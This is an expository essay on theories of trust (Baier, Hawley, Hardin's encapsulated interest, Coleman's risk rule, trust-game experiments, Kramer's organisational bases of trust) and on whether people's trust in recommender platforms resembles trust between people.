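# Trust between people and trust in automated platforms: interests, relationships, repetition and vulnerability

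## What trust is and the five elements ascribed to it

Trust is an attitude people have towards those they depend on and hope are trustworthy. Philosophers and social scientists have mostly used trust between two people as their model, then asked how far it applies to governments, companies, robots and the software that chooses what people see on a screen.

When parents leave a small child with a sitter for the evening, the parents are the trusters and the sitter is the trustee. They need her to be competent and willing to do what she agreed to do, and they accept that she could harm them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, they would not need to trust her if something guaranteed a safe evening.

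### Reliance, trustworthiness and distrust

The parents also rely on the sitter. To rely on someone or something is to act on the expectation that they will behave in a certain way, whatever the reason. People rely on chairs and alarm clocks as well as on each other. Reliance does not require certainty. In the philosopher Richard Holton's account, people need only plan around the supposition that something will happen, which they can do while doubting it. Most philosophers treat trust as reliance with something added, though Townley and Garfield, in *Public Trust* (2013), describe trusting a colleague without finding her reliable, which suggests that trust can exist without reliance.

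The usual test for what trust adds to reliance comes from the philosopher Annette Baier, who asks whether a failure betrays someone or only disappoints them. An alarm clock that fails to ring disappoints its owner, but a sitter who goes out drinking and leaves the child alone betrays the parents. The test also separates trust from reliance in dealings between people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells a case from Katherine Hawley, in which someone always brings too much lunch to work and a colleague eats the leftovers. The colleague relies on the extra food but has no reason to feel betrayed on a day when there is none, because nobody committed to providing it. If the two regularly ate together and had talked yesterday about what today's lunch would be, a missing lunch would call for an apology.

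The test has exceptions. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while half expecting the teenager to abuse the favour, hoping that the duty of looking after it will teach responsibility. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, and when it fails the parents are more likely to feel disappointed than betrayed.

Philosophers also disagree about why trust, unlike mere reliance, can be betrayed. For Baier, the truster counts on the trustee's goodwill. For Hawley, the truster believes that the trustee has a commitment, which may be explicit or merely implied by a role. Holton points to the truster's stance of treating the trustee as a person who answers for what they do. All three proposals face objections. A confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim, so relying on goodwill is not enough for trust. Against Hawley, Andrew Kirton describes a shipwrecked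 sailor struggling in the water while the officers sat in lifeboats. The sailor trusted the rescuers to ignore their commitment to save officers first, and he felt betrayed when they honoured it.

More deflationary theories, which Karen Jones calls "risk-assessment" views, drop the added part and hold that to trust someone is to judge that the risk of relying on them is low. Critics object that this leaves no difference between trusting a sitter and relying on a clock. If trust is a judgement of low risk, a person can trust a thermostat. If trust requires goodwill, whatever is trusted must be capable of goodwill, and if it requires a commitment, someone must have made one.

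Trust is the parents' attitude toward the sitter, while trustworthiness is the quality in the sitter that makes their trust well placed. Parents who have read glowing references may have good reason to trust a careless sitter, and a careful sitter who is new in town may find nobody willing to hire her. The political theorist Russell Hardin thought that writers on trust constantly confuse the two. Cook, introducing the collection *Trust in Society*, reports his complaint and infers that much public worry about declining trust is really about a lack of trustworthiness. The two problems call for different remedies, since better advertising might raise the parents' trust in a careless sitter but would leave the child worse off.

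Distrust, finally, is more than the absence of trust. The parents have no attitude towards most of the teenagers in their town. Jones, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, calls trust and distrust contraries with "a neutral space" between them. Nobody can hold both attitudes to the same person about the same matter, but it is easy to hold neither. Declining to rely on someone is also different from distrusting them. A sitter would not mind learning that parents passed her over because she had an exam in the morning, but she would mind learning that they thought her careless. They need not think her malicious to distrust her, which is one of Hawley's reasons for rejecting the idea that distrust is an expectation of ill will. People can also rely on someone they distrust, as parents do when an emergency leaves them with one available sitter and they spend the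 evening checking their phones.

### Trusting someone with something

Nissenbaum points out in *Securing Trust Online* (2001) that trust nearly always has an object as well as two parties. She uses Baier's example of trusting a plumber with her pipes but not her daughter, and the reverse for a babysitter. The standard form is "A trusts B with respect to X". Hardin writes "A trusts B to do X", and thinks that "A trusts B" alone makes little sense except as shorthand for a list of such things. Cook gives the example of someone she might trust with her money, her mail and even her cat while she is on holiday, but not with her car or her child.

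A few philosophers think that trusting a person is more basic than trusting them to do a particular thing. Paul Faulkner points to infants, who trust their mothers without having any task in mind. Jacopo Domenicucci and Holton compare trust with love, which hardly anyone would analyse as loving a person *for* some particular thing. Hawley's account suggests a reply, that simply trusting someone means relying on them to meet whatever commitments they have. This fits adults better than infants, who presumably don't know what a commitment is.

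The longer form is more useful, at least for dealings between a customer and a company. Nissenbaum observed in 2001 that many consumers had learned to trust Amazon to deliver their orders but not to trust it with their personal information. Similarly, someone who says they trust YouTube may mean that they trust it to keep their viewing history private or to pick a good next video, and evidence that it does one is hardly evidence that it does the other.

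### The five elements

The case of the next video is close to the one that interested Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, three researchers at MIT, in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023). They study platforms. A platform here is a service that learns from its users' behaviour and decides what to show or offer them, together with the company that runs it. Some users respond by acting strategically. A Facebook user may leave an interesting post unclicked, for example, because a click would bring a flood of similar posts. Cen and colleagues connect this behaviour with a lack of trust, and they give a mathematical definition of a trustworthy platform. To tie the definition to what other scholars mean by trust, they list five elements that they find in the literature:

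1. **Overlapping interests.** The trustee need not want everything the truster wants, so long as the trustee's behaviour takes some of the truster's interests into account. The sitter wants her fee and a quiet evening, the parents want the child safe, and a sleeping child suits them all.
2. **Expected gain.** Trust arises when the truster expects to gain from the dealing, and distrust when the truster expects to lose by it unless they act strategically. Parents who feel they must lock away the whisky before the sitter arrives are some way towards distrust.
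3. **Dependence on the parties.** Whether trust is in order may depend on who the truster and the trustee are, so a trustee need not be trustworthy to everyone. A sitter who is devoted to her nephew may be offhand with a stranger's son.
4. **Repeated dealings.** Trust generally has a point only where the truster will have to rely on the trustee again, and the truster must believe that the trustee values a continued relationship. A sitter who hopes for work next Friday has a reason to take care this Friday.
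5. **Vulnerability.** To trust is to let someone else affect one's interests, which makes harm possible. The parents are across town, and the sitter has the child.

Some of these elements are contestable even for sitters. A family on holiday may hire a sitter through the hotel, knowing they will never see her again, and most people would still say that the family trusts her. The word "generally" in the fourth element leaves room for such cases but does not explain them. The second element is hard to reconcile with the neutral space between trust and distrust, since it mentions only people who expect to gain or to lose. It also counts too much as distrust, since parents who expect a bad evening because the sitter has a heavy cold expect a loss without distrusting anyone.

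The list also mixes trust with trustworthiness, a confusion Hardin complained about. Cen and colleagues introduce the list under the heading of trustworthiness but then call its items elements of trust. One fact about the sitter is that she takes some of the parents' interests into account, while the parents' expected gain and possible harm are facts about the parents and their situation. Repeated dealings concern both sides, because they give the parents a reason to care whether they can trust the sitter and the sitter a reason to deserve that trust. The mixture matters little for Cen and colleagues' purposes, because their formal definition concerns only the platform's side. But anyone who wants to know whether people's trust in a platform is well placed has to distinguish trust from trustworthiness.

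The list combines ideas from three works, none of which gives it in this form. One, Kramer's *Trust and distrust in organizations* (1999), reviews research on what trust does inside organisations and what forms it takes there. Another, Hardin's book *Trust* (2006), centres on the idea that the truster can count on the trustee because the trustee wants their relationship to last. The first and fourth elements together come close to restating that idea.

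The remaining work, Nissenbaum's essay, gives a rather different list of five things that prompt people to trust. They are the other party's history and reputation, their personal characteristics, the relationship between the two parties, the role the other party fills, and the setting in which they all act. An airline passenger has some reason to trust the pilot because the pilot is on the same plane and also wants to land safely. But the passenger shares that interest, and the pilot would not hand over the controls because of it. The pilot's role is a better reason for trust because it requires training and accreditation.

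Cen and colleagues deliberately leave out reputation, credibility and virtue, which they class as perceived qualities of the trustee. They leave these for later work, partly to stay close to Hardin. The choice is defensible for a mathematical model in which the user already knows how the platform works. But it means the five elements omit what most parents looking for a sitter would check first, since they usually begin by asking another family.

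### A recommender in the sitter's place

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers would agree that it is coherent to speak of trusting institutions or robots only if such trust shares important features with trust between people. The five elements are one proposal about what those features are, so we can ask whether each applies to a machine.

Cen and colleagues describe a YouTube viewer who likes "junk" videos in one mood and "healthy" ones in another. Suppose that the recommender, the software that picks the videos, can represent only one taste per person. The viewer then does better by acting strategically, perhaps by keeping a separate account for each mood, as some people reportedly do. Does this recommender take any of the viewer's interests into account, or does it serve them only when that keeps the viewer watching? Does the viewer expect to benefit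 overall, given the nuisance of a second account? Could the same software be trustworthy for a viewer with a single steady taste but not for this one? The viewer will be back tomorrow, but it is not obvious that this gives anyone a reason to treat this particular viewer well tonight. And if the viewer spends the evening on videos they later regret, is that a betrayal, or is it more like a malfunction, as when an alarm clock fails to ring?

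There are three answers. Cen and colleagues think the elements of trust between people carry over to trust in platforms. In their model, the user and the platform each have something to gain, they interact repeatedly, and the platform's actions affect how well the user fares.

The opposing answer is that people can rely on a machine but cannot trust it. Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that only things with wills can be trusted. She interprets "will" broadly, so that firms and government bodies have one but ordinary machinery does not. She also allows for artificial agents, so her view does not rule out trust in every machine.

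Her willingness to count firms among the things people can trust allows a third answer, that a viewer who claims to trust YouTube really trusts, or distrusts, the people who build and run it. This answer fits the terms Nissenbaum uses in her essay. She reserves "trust" for trustees to whom people are willing to attribute intentions or interests, including organisations, and uses "confidence" for trust in technical systems. But she makes this distinction for practical reasons, and says she has no deep disagreement with those who write about trust in the systems themselves.

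## Hardin's account: I trust you because you want our relationship to last

Hardin's theory of trust requires less of a trustee than most rival theories do. The trustee only has to want to keep dealing with the truster and see that this depends on treating the truster well, without needing goodwill or a prior commitment. Companies plausibly meet that condition, since they want their customers to come back, which may be one reason Cen and colleagues follow Hardin so closely in their list.

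Hardin calls his theory encapsulated interest. I trust you because "You value the continuation of our relationship", which gives you an interest of your own in taking my interests into account. The passage is from *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) and is quoted on the website of InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records. A babysitter who wants the parents to call again next Friday, for example, knows they won't if they come home to a frightened child. The child's welfare has become part of her own interest, which is what Hardin means by "encapsulated".

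Hardin (2004), in *Internet Capital*, adds that trusting someone in this way means believing that they have a strong interest in not letting you down, rather than believing that they never will. He also thinks that nobody can have very many such relationships, so most dealings with strangers have to rest on something other than trust.

On this view trust is a belief. Simpson (2023), in *The Value of Trust*, quotes Hardin as holding that "I believe you are trustworthy" and "I trust you" are equivalent.### Why shared interests are not enough

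Two people can want the same outcome without either having a reason to trust the other. Hardin mentions driving on the right in North America as a convention that sustains itself, because each driver does better by keeping to it. All drivers want to avoid a crash, but an oncoming driver would keep to the right no matter whom she met, and she has no relationship with the other drivers that she wants to preserve.

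A person can be perfectly reliable without being trustworthy. *The Problem of Trust* (Faulkner 2017) retells Hardin's example of Immanuel Kant, who walked past his neighbours' windows so punctually that they could rely on him as they would on a clock. Hardin says the neighbours could trust Kant to do this only if he had their interests at heart when he decided to take his walk, but he didn't, and they didn't think he did.

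The distinction matters when the two parties' interests diverge. Suppose a sitter stays in all evening only because she has nowhere better to be. The parents get what they want until somebody invites her to a party. A sitter who wants them to hire her again next week has a reason to turn the party down, because the parents would mind if she went.

Hardin also excludes cases in which a third party forces the trustee to behave. He asks readers to whom they would sell a house on a legally unenforceable promise of large monthly payments for the next twenty years. The answer is presumably almost nobody. With an enforceable contract, people sell houses to strangers because they rely on the courts to make the buyer pay. Similarly, if a husband stays faithful only because adultery is a crime, his wife has reason to rely on the law but not to trust him.

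The philosopher Lawrence Becker objected that trust of Hardin's kind is just knowledge and power, since the truster knows the trustee's interests and can punish cheating. Farrell (2004), in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, answers with an example of Hardin's. A man who holds a gun to someone's head has power over his victim and knows the victim has an overwhelming interest in obeying. Nobody would say that he trusts the victim, because he is too certain of what the victim will do. This reply shows that power and knowledge can exist without trust, but it distinguishes trust only by degree of certainty, and a sitter with no other income may be nearly as predictable as someone at gunpoint. Hardin's definition separates the two cases better, because the sitter wants the relationship to continue and the victim wants it to end.

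Reputation can give a trustee reason to be reliable even with people she will never meet again. A babysitter who works through a hotel won't see a family after they check out, but she wants the hotel to keep calling her, and the hotel will hear any complaint. Hardin thinks a good reputation is evidence of the trustee's future interests, because someone with a good name wants to keep it. People usually treat a reputation as a record of past conduct that reveals someone's character, which Hardin thinks is almost always a mistake, at least for risky exchanges.

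Hardin's example is John Wanamaker, who ran a department store in Philadelphia when nearly all sellers left buyers to look out for themselves. To attract customers, Wanamaker advertised that he would take back anything he sold and refund the full price, no questions asked. A shopper who knew nothing about his character could still see that he would lose by breaking a public promise.

Hardin puts Amazon in the same class, as a business that needs repeat customers. Yet he also writes that in his dealings with stores "trust is not an issue" and only competence matters, which includes a store's understanding that it needs its reputation. His theory can be used to explain why people trust companies, but he did not describe his own shopping that way.

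### The arithmetic

For example, suppose a supplier delivers stock to a small shop every month and collects payment afterwards. Each delivery costs her £80 and she charges £100 for it, so she gains £20 if the shopkeeper pays and loses £80 if he disappears. Suing him would cost more than he owes.

The sociologist James Coleman gave a rule for decisions like hers. Let G be what the truster gains if the trustee behaves well, L what the truster loses if not, and p the probability of good behaviour. Relying on the trustee is worthwhile, on average, when

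pG > (1 − p)L, which is the same as p > L/(G + L).

For the supplier, L/(G + L) is 80/100, so she should deliver only if she puts the chance of payment above 0.8. She can expect to make £10 per delivery if the chance is 0.9 (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 80), and to lose £10 if it is 0.7.

Coleman's rule takes p as given. Hardin (1992), in *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust*, objects that existing accounts base trust on objective assessments of risk, when people can use only what they know. After two shopkeepers cheat her, a supplier may put p at 0.6 and turn away an honest customer. Hardin points out that bad experience can make people miss opportunities for mutual gain in this way. The distrust may also persist, since a supplier who turns the customer away never finds out that she was wrong.

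Where should her estimate come from? Hardin's theory directs her to the shopkeeper's side of the arrangement. He sells each delivery for £110, so he earns £10 a month by paying her. He could instead sell the stock off in a hurry for £40, keep the money and never deal with her again. Call his monthly earnings from honouring her trust h, and his one-off takings from abusing it t. The remaining quantity is the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value to him today of a pound next month. It falls below 1 if he is impatient, or if the arrangement might end for some unrelated reason. The value to him of paying every month is

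h + δh + δ²h + … = h/(1 − δ).

He does at least as well by paying as by cheating when h/(1 − δ) ≥ t, or equivalently when δ ≥ 1 − h/t. With h = 10 and t = 40, δ must be at least 0.75. If δ is 0.9, the relationship is worth £100 to him, so he would lose by giving it up for £40. If δ is 0.5, it is worth only £20, and the supplier should expect to lose her stock.

The formula also supports Hardin's remark that even people in ongoing relationships cannot trust each other with very large sums. If cheating would bring the shopkeeper £200 while paying earned him £10 a month, δ would have to be at least 0.95. The calculation assumes that the supplier notices when the shopkeeper cheats and then stops delivering for good. Trusters who cannot tell good treatment from bad, or who have nowhere else to go, give the trustee much less reason to treat them well.

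Faulkner notes that the case for cooperation breaks down once the parties know which dealing will be the last. Suppose the supplier announces in January that she will retire after the December delivery. In December the shopkeeper has no future deliveries to protect, so he takes £40 rather than £10. The supplier expects this and does not deliver in December. That makes November the last delivery, and the same reasoning applies to it, then to October, and so on back to January. An uncertain ending does less damage, because δ already includes the chance of another month.

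Hardin worried about endings of this sort on the Internet, where the other party "may evaporate into the ether at any moment". He thought sudden withdrawal was rarer in small communities and among friends, although friends sometimes break off relations after a quarrel. Companies can also reach a last round, for instance when they are about to close.

Very little of this mathematics is Hardin's. The rule for the truster is Coleman's, and the shopkeeper's calculation and the unravelling are standard results about repeated games. Hardin adds the claim that to trust someone is usually to believe that they are in the position of a shopkeeper with a high δ and will take the truster's interests into account for that reason. The supplier's p then depends on how sure she is that the shopkeeper wants to keep her as a supplier.

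### People who pay in December

The unravelling argument assumes that both parties care only about the money and that each knows this about the other. Some shopkeepers would pay for the December delivery anyway. If the supplier is more than 80% sure that her shopkeeper is one of them, then by Coleman's rule she should deliver, even though the relationship is about to end.

The philosopher Simpson argues against Hardin that such people are too important to leave out. He thinks many socially important kinds of trustworthiness do not come merely from people pursuing their interests in response to rewards and penalties, and that moral character plausibly explains at least some of them. Faulkner similarly objects that a trustee can encapsulate the truster's interests only while the exchange is ongoing, yet people follow directions from strangers they will never see again.

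Hardin accepts that a person's character can be a credible ground for trust, whether they have a moral commitment to keeping agreements or a strong commitment to being reliable. But he thinks encapsulated interest is far more common than either. Much of the dispute is therefore about how often each motive is at work, which conceptual argument can't settle. His view also leaves room for Simpson's claim that interest fails to explain some important cases.

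Hardin adds in a footnote that one family may trust a sitter whom another distrusts. If trustworthiness were a matter of character, he says, one of the families would have to be mistaken. If it depends on encapsulated interest, both can be right, because the sitter may be eager to keep working for one family and indifferent about the other. This is a good argument against the view that trustworthiness is always a general trait. It is weaker against the view that moral commitments can be to particular people, since a promise binds the sitter only to the family she made it to.

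Hardin's defenders can also try to explain more cases of trust in terms of interest. Cook contrasts Hardin's view with that of Messick and Kramer, who base trust on the trustee's presumed honesty. Cook explains that a trustee's interests can encapsulate the truster's in two ways. The trustee may want to maintain the relationship, or may identify so closely with the truster that the truster's welfare matters to the trustee directly, as a child's does to its mother. Only acts done for purely moral reasons fall outside the theory, and Cook thinks that many apparent examples of such acts fit it fairly well when examined.

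The wider version avoids the unravelling argument, since a mother does not stop caring about her child when she learns that they have one day left together. But it also loses most of what made the theory distinctive, because a trustee who values the truster's welfare directly looks a lot like someone with Baier's goodwill. The narrower version remains distinct from Baier's account, but Simpson raises a different objection to it. An egoist, who cares about others only so far as they affect her own good, can see the use of trusting people and of being trustworthy to them. She cannot have a trusting friendship, because part of what makes such a friendship good is that each friend cares about the other. Simpson concludes that an account of trust is inadequate if an egoist could endorse all the value it attributes to trust. Hardin could fairly answer that he set out to explain why people cooperate,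 which does not require a theory of friendship.

The philosopher David Gauthier argued that self-interest could explain why people have good characters in the first place. Others avoid people who will cheat whenever they would gain by it, so someone with a settled disposition to cooperate fairly gets more chances to cooperate and does better overall. On this argument, the shopkeeper who pays in December has profited from having that disposition, even if he loses £30 on the day.

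Faulkner replies that Gauthier's argument works only if others can tell honest traders from dishonest ones, or if there are enough honest traders to make the risk worth taking. He compares dishonest traders, who profit by looking honest, to Viceroy butterflies, which blue jays could safely eat but often leave alone because they look like bad-tasting Monarchs. As more dishonest traders pass as honest, people become warier of everyone. How many honest traders there will eventually be depends on the society, so Gauthier's argument doesn't help a supplier who knows nothing about hers.

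### Wanting to be well thought of

Pettit describes a motive for being trustworthy that can operate in a single dealing and does not depend on special virtue. Besides money and goods, people want others to like, respect and admire them. As Faulkner explains the argument, trusting someone shows them, and anyone watching, that the truster thinks well of them. The trustee is likely to want to keep that good opinion, and so has a reason to do what the truster is counting on. A truster who understands this may therefore have a reason to trust someone without earlier evidence that they are trustworthy.

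By delivering, the supplier has given the shopkeeper something new to lose. In December he gets £10 if he pays her and £40 if he disappears, so he will pay if her good opinion and that of any onlookers are together worth at least £30 to him.

Faulkner accepts that Pettit has identified a real reason for relying on people, but doubts that it is enough. Some people may not care what a particular truster thinks of them. Those who do care have other desires too, and the truster has to judge that their desire for her good opinion will outweigh the others. A supplier who knows nothing about the shopkeeper cannot judge whether he values her respect at £30 or £3.

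Hardin could reply along similar lines. If the shopkeeper cares about the onlookers because they might supply him next year, his motive is what Hardin already calls reputation. His only other motive is the wish to be well thought of by someone he will never see again, which Hardin could say is usually weak. But this wish is not a form of encapsulated interest, because the relationship is over. So if it turns out to be strong, Pettit has found a kind of trustworthiness that rests on self-interest in a broad sense but that Hardin's theory misses.

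Pettit and Hardin agree more closely about the Internet. Pettit (2004) argues that it offers new opportunities for reliance but generally not for trust, at least between people who do not otherwise know each other. Hardin reached much the same conclusion that year, arguing that most online relationships are too thin and too narrow in focus.

### Strangers with five dollars

Psychologists and economists have used an experiment called the trust game to study one-off dealings. *Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, describes a version in which two strangers play only once. A participant receives $5 and may keep it or give it to a partner. If the participant gives it away, it grows to $20, and the partner can return $10 or keep everything. A partner who cares only about money will keep the $20, and a participant who expects this will keep the $5.

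In the original two studies, published in 2009, Fetchenhauer and Dunning also asked participants how likely they thought the partner was to return the money. They separately asked what chance of winning participants would want before staking $5 on a lottery that paid $10. On a purely financial view, participants whose estimate for the partner was at least as high as the chance they wanted in the lottery should have handed over the money, and everyone else should have kept it.

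| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the chance that the partner would return $10 | 45% | 59% |
| Average chance of winning required for the lottery | 62% | 75% |
| Participants who should have handed over the $5, judging by their own answers | 30% | 30% |
| Participants who did hand it over | 64% | 56% |
| People who returned $10 when in the partner's position | 79% | 90% |

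About twice as many people trusted as should have, judging by their own answers. But this result depends heavily on the lottery question. The participant stands to gain $5 or lose $5, so Coleman's rule sets the threshold at 0.5, and the average estimate in the second study was above that. Participants in that study look imprudent only because most of them disliked financial risk. Participants in both studies were also too pessimistic. At the rates in the bottom row, those who handed over $5 got back an average of $7.90 in the first study and $9 in the second.

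Dunning and colleagues think that participants hand over the money because they feel they ought to, and in particular because refusing would insult the partner's character. To test this, they had the partner flip a coin instead of choosing, so that the outcome no longer depended on the partner's character. The participant's odds improved slightly, yet the share who handed over the money fell from 67% to 44%. Participants also said that keeping the $5 was less rude when a coin would decide. Simpson gives an everyday example of the same pressure. Asking a passer-by for directions, thanking her, and then asking the person next to her the same question plainly insults her.

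Other findings support this. How tense or guilty participants expected to feel about keeping the money explained 13% of the variation in whether they trusted, while how likely they thought repayment was explained 9%. Of those who trusted, 41% said they did not want to or had mixed feelings about it, but only 18% said they should not or had mixed feelings about whether they should. Generosity does not seem to explain the trust, because people were no more willing to bet on a coin flip when a win would also pay $10 to someone else.

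The researchers then compared the trust game with a variant of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. In two unpublished studies, 121 and 97 students played both games. In each game, a participant who played safe got $5, while one who took the risk got $10 if the partner cooperated and nothing if the partner did not. In the trust game, 63% of students in the first study and 56% in the second took the risk, compared with only 31% and 36% in the other game. When they were told afterwards that the two situations were essentially the same, many students looked puzzled and went back through their questionnaires.

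In the trust game, the partner chooses after learning that the participant has trusted them, a compliment the partner in the other game doesn't receive. This difference matters to Pettit's argument. Participants expected somewhat better behaviour in the trust game (44% and 49%, against 39% and 34%), but the researchers found that this explained only part of the gap.

One reply open to Hardin is that handing over $5 is not trust. For Hardin, trust is the belief that the partner is trustworthy, and a participant who puts the chance of repayment at 45% does not believe this. Dunning and colleagues nearly concede the point when they describe people as distrustful in their beliefs and trusting in their behaviour.

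Hardin could also point out that the stakes were small. He says that trust grows out of dealings in which people have something at stake, often something very significant, and when the researchers asked participants why they had given the money away, the most common answer was "It's only $5." But that answer doesn't quite explain their choice, because some of the same people had refused to stake $5 on a lottery. When the researchers pointed this out, those participants couldn't explain the difference.

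A more interesting reply draws on Hardin's account of small societies, which he takes from David Hume. Where everyone can watch everyone else, cooperating is in each person's interest, and people may come to regard it as simply right. Participants may bring to the laboratory manners they learned among people they would meet again. Dunning and colleagues similarly propose that communities have norms of trust which children pick up without knowing the reasons for them. Self-interest could then explain why the norm exists, even though it does not explain what any one participant does with the $5.

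Hardin's account explains the partners' behaviour less easily than the participants'. The partners had $20 and no relationship to protect, yet most of them gave half the money back. They honoured trust less often when the decision to trust was completely private, which suggests that some of them cared what others thought, as Pettit would expect. Habit may explain the rest, but a habit of repaying strangers when nobody is looking is close to what Simpson means by character.

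## Kramer and Nissenbaum: trust depends on the people involved and on accepting risk

A hospital nurse may give a patient a drug prepared by a pharmacist she has never met. The pharmacist could do serious harm, but they have no relationship that either might want to continue, so Hardin's theory hardly applies to them. Roderick Kramer, a social psychologist at Stanford, studies trust among people in the nurse's position, and Nissenbaum has written about trust between strangers on the early Web. Their work is most relevant to two of the five elements, that trust depends on who the parties are and that it leaves the truster open to harm.

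### Trust as calculation and trust as orientation

In *Trust and distrust in organizations*, Kramer contrasts two views of the decision to trust. One is that it is a calculation about risk, like that of the supplier who delivers stock only if she thinks the chance of payment is above 0.8. The other is that it is an orientation towards other people, which depends on how the truster sees them and what ties she thinks she has to them.

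On the calculating view of trust, as *Trust in Context* explains it, a lender considers the borrower's finances and the risk of default, and may hesitate to lend even to someone close to her if she could lose too much. On the other view, a woman might lend her sister £500 without considering any of this, because they are sisters. Philosophers divide along similar lines. *Risk and Trust* (2012) traces the risk-assessment view to Thomas Hobbes and contrasts it with views on which people rely on each other out of habit or for social or moral reasons.

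A single decision rarely shows which view is right, because a calculating lender can treat sisterhood as evidence that a loan will be repaid. But the views differ on how trust begins and how it responds to control. Weber, Malhotra and Murnighan (2005), in *Normal acts of irrational trust*, connect what Kramer calls "trust as rational choice" with two common expectations, that trust grows in small steps as good dealings accumulate and that it collapses after an unexpected breach. People who trust each other on their first morning together don't fit the rational-choice view well, and neither do employees who behave worse after their employer installs a camera, since on that view a camera should make good behaviour more likely.

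Research on bosses suggests that being predictable is not enough to win extra effort from employees. Kramer and Cook, introducing a 2004 collection also called *Trust and distrust in organizations*, describe a study by Kurt Dirks and Daniel Skarlicki of employees at a large bank. Employees who thought their leader had integrity did more helpful things outside their job descriptions, but only if they also thought the leader and the bank were benevolent. At moderate or low levels of perceived benevolence, integrity made no significant difference. This seems to fit the orientation view, because an honest boss is already fairly predictable, but it can also be explained by self-interest. An employee whose boss is honest but doesn't care about her can predict that her extra work will earn her nothing.

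### Six bases of trust at work

Kramer surveys six things that lead people in organisations to trust one another: disposition, shared history, third parties, group membership, roles and rules.

Some people trust more readily than others, whoever they are dealing with. Two new employees may have the same evidence about their colleagues, yet on their first day one leaves her phone on her desk at lunchtime and the other locks his in a drawer. A trusting disposition can explain why someone trusts, but it gives no reason to think the trust is well placed.

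Shared history does give a reason. Suppose a programmer needs a colleague to check her code by Friday each week. In a model from 1970, Boyle and Bonacich proposed that people's expectations move towards their latest experience, in proportion to how far it differed from what they expected. If p is her estimate that he will keep his promise, then after each Friday

new p = p + a(x − p),

where x is 1 if he kept the promise and 0 if he broke it, and a is the weight she gives to one experience. Say she starts at 0.5 and a is 0.2. Three kept promises take her to 0.6, 0.68 and 0.744. One broken promise then takes her back to about 0.595, which wipes out slightly more than the last two Fridays gained. The model therefore produces some of the familiar lopsidedness of trust, which people build slowly and can lose fast. To lose nearly all of it in one week, though, she would have to give bad news much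 more weight than good.

People who have no history with someone can rely on what others say about that person. Burt and Knez studied managers in a high-technology firm and found that gossip spread second-hand knowledge about who could be trusted. This knowledge tended to be one-sided. Burt and Knez thought that people prefer to pass on what they believe the listener wants to hear, so a manager who already gets on well with a colleague will mostly hear good things about that colleague, and her trust may grow without her having learned much.

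People can trust a stranger simply because they belong to the same group. An employee holds a security door open for a stranger because the stranger is wearing the company's lanyard, even though a thief could wear one too. The psychologist Marilynn Brewer explains that trusting members of one's own group seems low-risk, and that people tend to assume fellow members are honest.

Roles are harder to fake. A site manager puts up a building from the drawings of a structural engineer she has never spoken to. As the psychologist Robyn Dawes put it, "We trust engineers because we trust engineering". The manager knows that becoming an engineer is difficult and takes years of training, and that somebody holds engineers to account. Getting to know the engineer might even reduce her trust. After one air crash, the cockpit recordings revealed that the pilot and co-pilot had discussed how little experience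 they had of icing, the danger they were facing. A passenger who overheard them would have trusted them less than one who knew only that they were pilots.

Finally, rules can create trust by showing people that others trust them. The political scientist Gary Miller describes how Hewlett-Packard let its engineers use any equipment in its laboratory stores and encouraged them to take it home. The company also had no time clocks and no locks on equipment rooms. Each engineer could see that management trusted her and that her colleagues knew they worked under the same rules.

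Kramer's survey supports Cen and colleagues' third element, that trust depends on the parties, though it does so in different ways. Disposition concerns only the truster, whereas shared history and group membership concern both parties, so they can give one person reason to trust a colleague when another person has none. Reasons based on a role do not vary in this way. If the site manager leaves, her replacement has the same reason to trust the engineer's drawings.

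### Trust without a shared history

A firm of ten people has 45 possible pairs of colleagues, and all of them can get to know each other. A firm of ten thousand has nearly fifty million pairs. Most of those pairs will never meet, and many who do will deal with each other only once, about one invoice or one patient, before one of them changes department, so they can't build up a record of kept promises.

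When people lack personal knowledge of one another, they rely on roles, rules and group membership to decide whom to trust. Gary Fine and Lori Holyfield observed this in the Minnesota Mycological Society, a club of amateur mushroom hunters, where trusting the wrong person can make a member ill or, rarely, kill them. Newcomers felt strong social pressure to eat dishes cooked by members whose track record they didn't know, and some were probably frightened. But experienced members took care to teach beginners how to identify mushrooms, and a member who made an unreasonable mistake lost credibility at once. Newcomers came to trust the club's way of producing competent cooks more than they trusted the individual cook.

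Groups that exist for only one job have even less time to build trust. Meyerson, Weick and colleagues (1996), in *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups*, argue that members of such groups have to decide quickly whether to trust each other, using whatever information they have. The paper calls this swift trust. A sound recordist who joins a film crew has to start work the same day, so the others assume from his role that he can do the job. They often also hedge. A producer may trust him but keep another recordist's number to limit the damage if he does the job badly.

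Robert, Dennis and Hung tested how trust of this kind forms in virtual teams, whose members may never meet in person. They varied team members' characteristics and behaviour to test a theory that trust forms in two stages. In the first stage, trust came mostly from how people categorised a team-mate and from their own disposition to trust.

Swift trust is a problem for Cen and colleagues' fourth element, repeated dealings. The film crew needs to trust the recordist this week to shoot the scene, even if none of them ever works with him again.

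Repeated dealings can still help trust by giving the truster evidence from the past and the trustee a reason to behave well in future. The crew has no past with the recordist, but he probably wants to work in films again, and producers talk to each other. The pharmacist has made up thousands of prescriptions for other nurses, in a profession that removes careless members. In both cases, the trustee's repeated dealings are with people other than the truster. Some temporary groups also include people who have worked together before. Clint Eastwood has said that he is confident with people who know his shorthand, because they share a history.

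Hardin would object that the nurse relies on the hospital and the professional regulator rather than trusting the pharmacist, just as the wife in his example relies on the law against adultery. Nissenbaum reports a similar reservation from the sociologist Adam Seligman, who would use the word "confidence" where the expectation of good conduct comes from a role or a similarity between the parties. (She uses the word for trust in technical systems.) If Hardin and Seligman are right, much of what Kramer surveys is not trust, and the claim that trust needs repetition holds, but mainly because of how they define trust. The nurse would still be angry with the pharmacist, and not only with the regulator, if she learned that he had been drunk.

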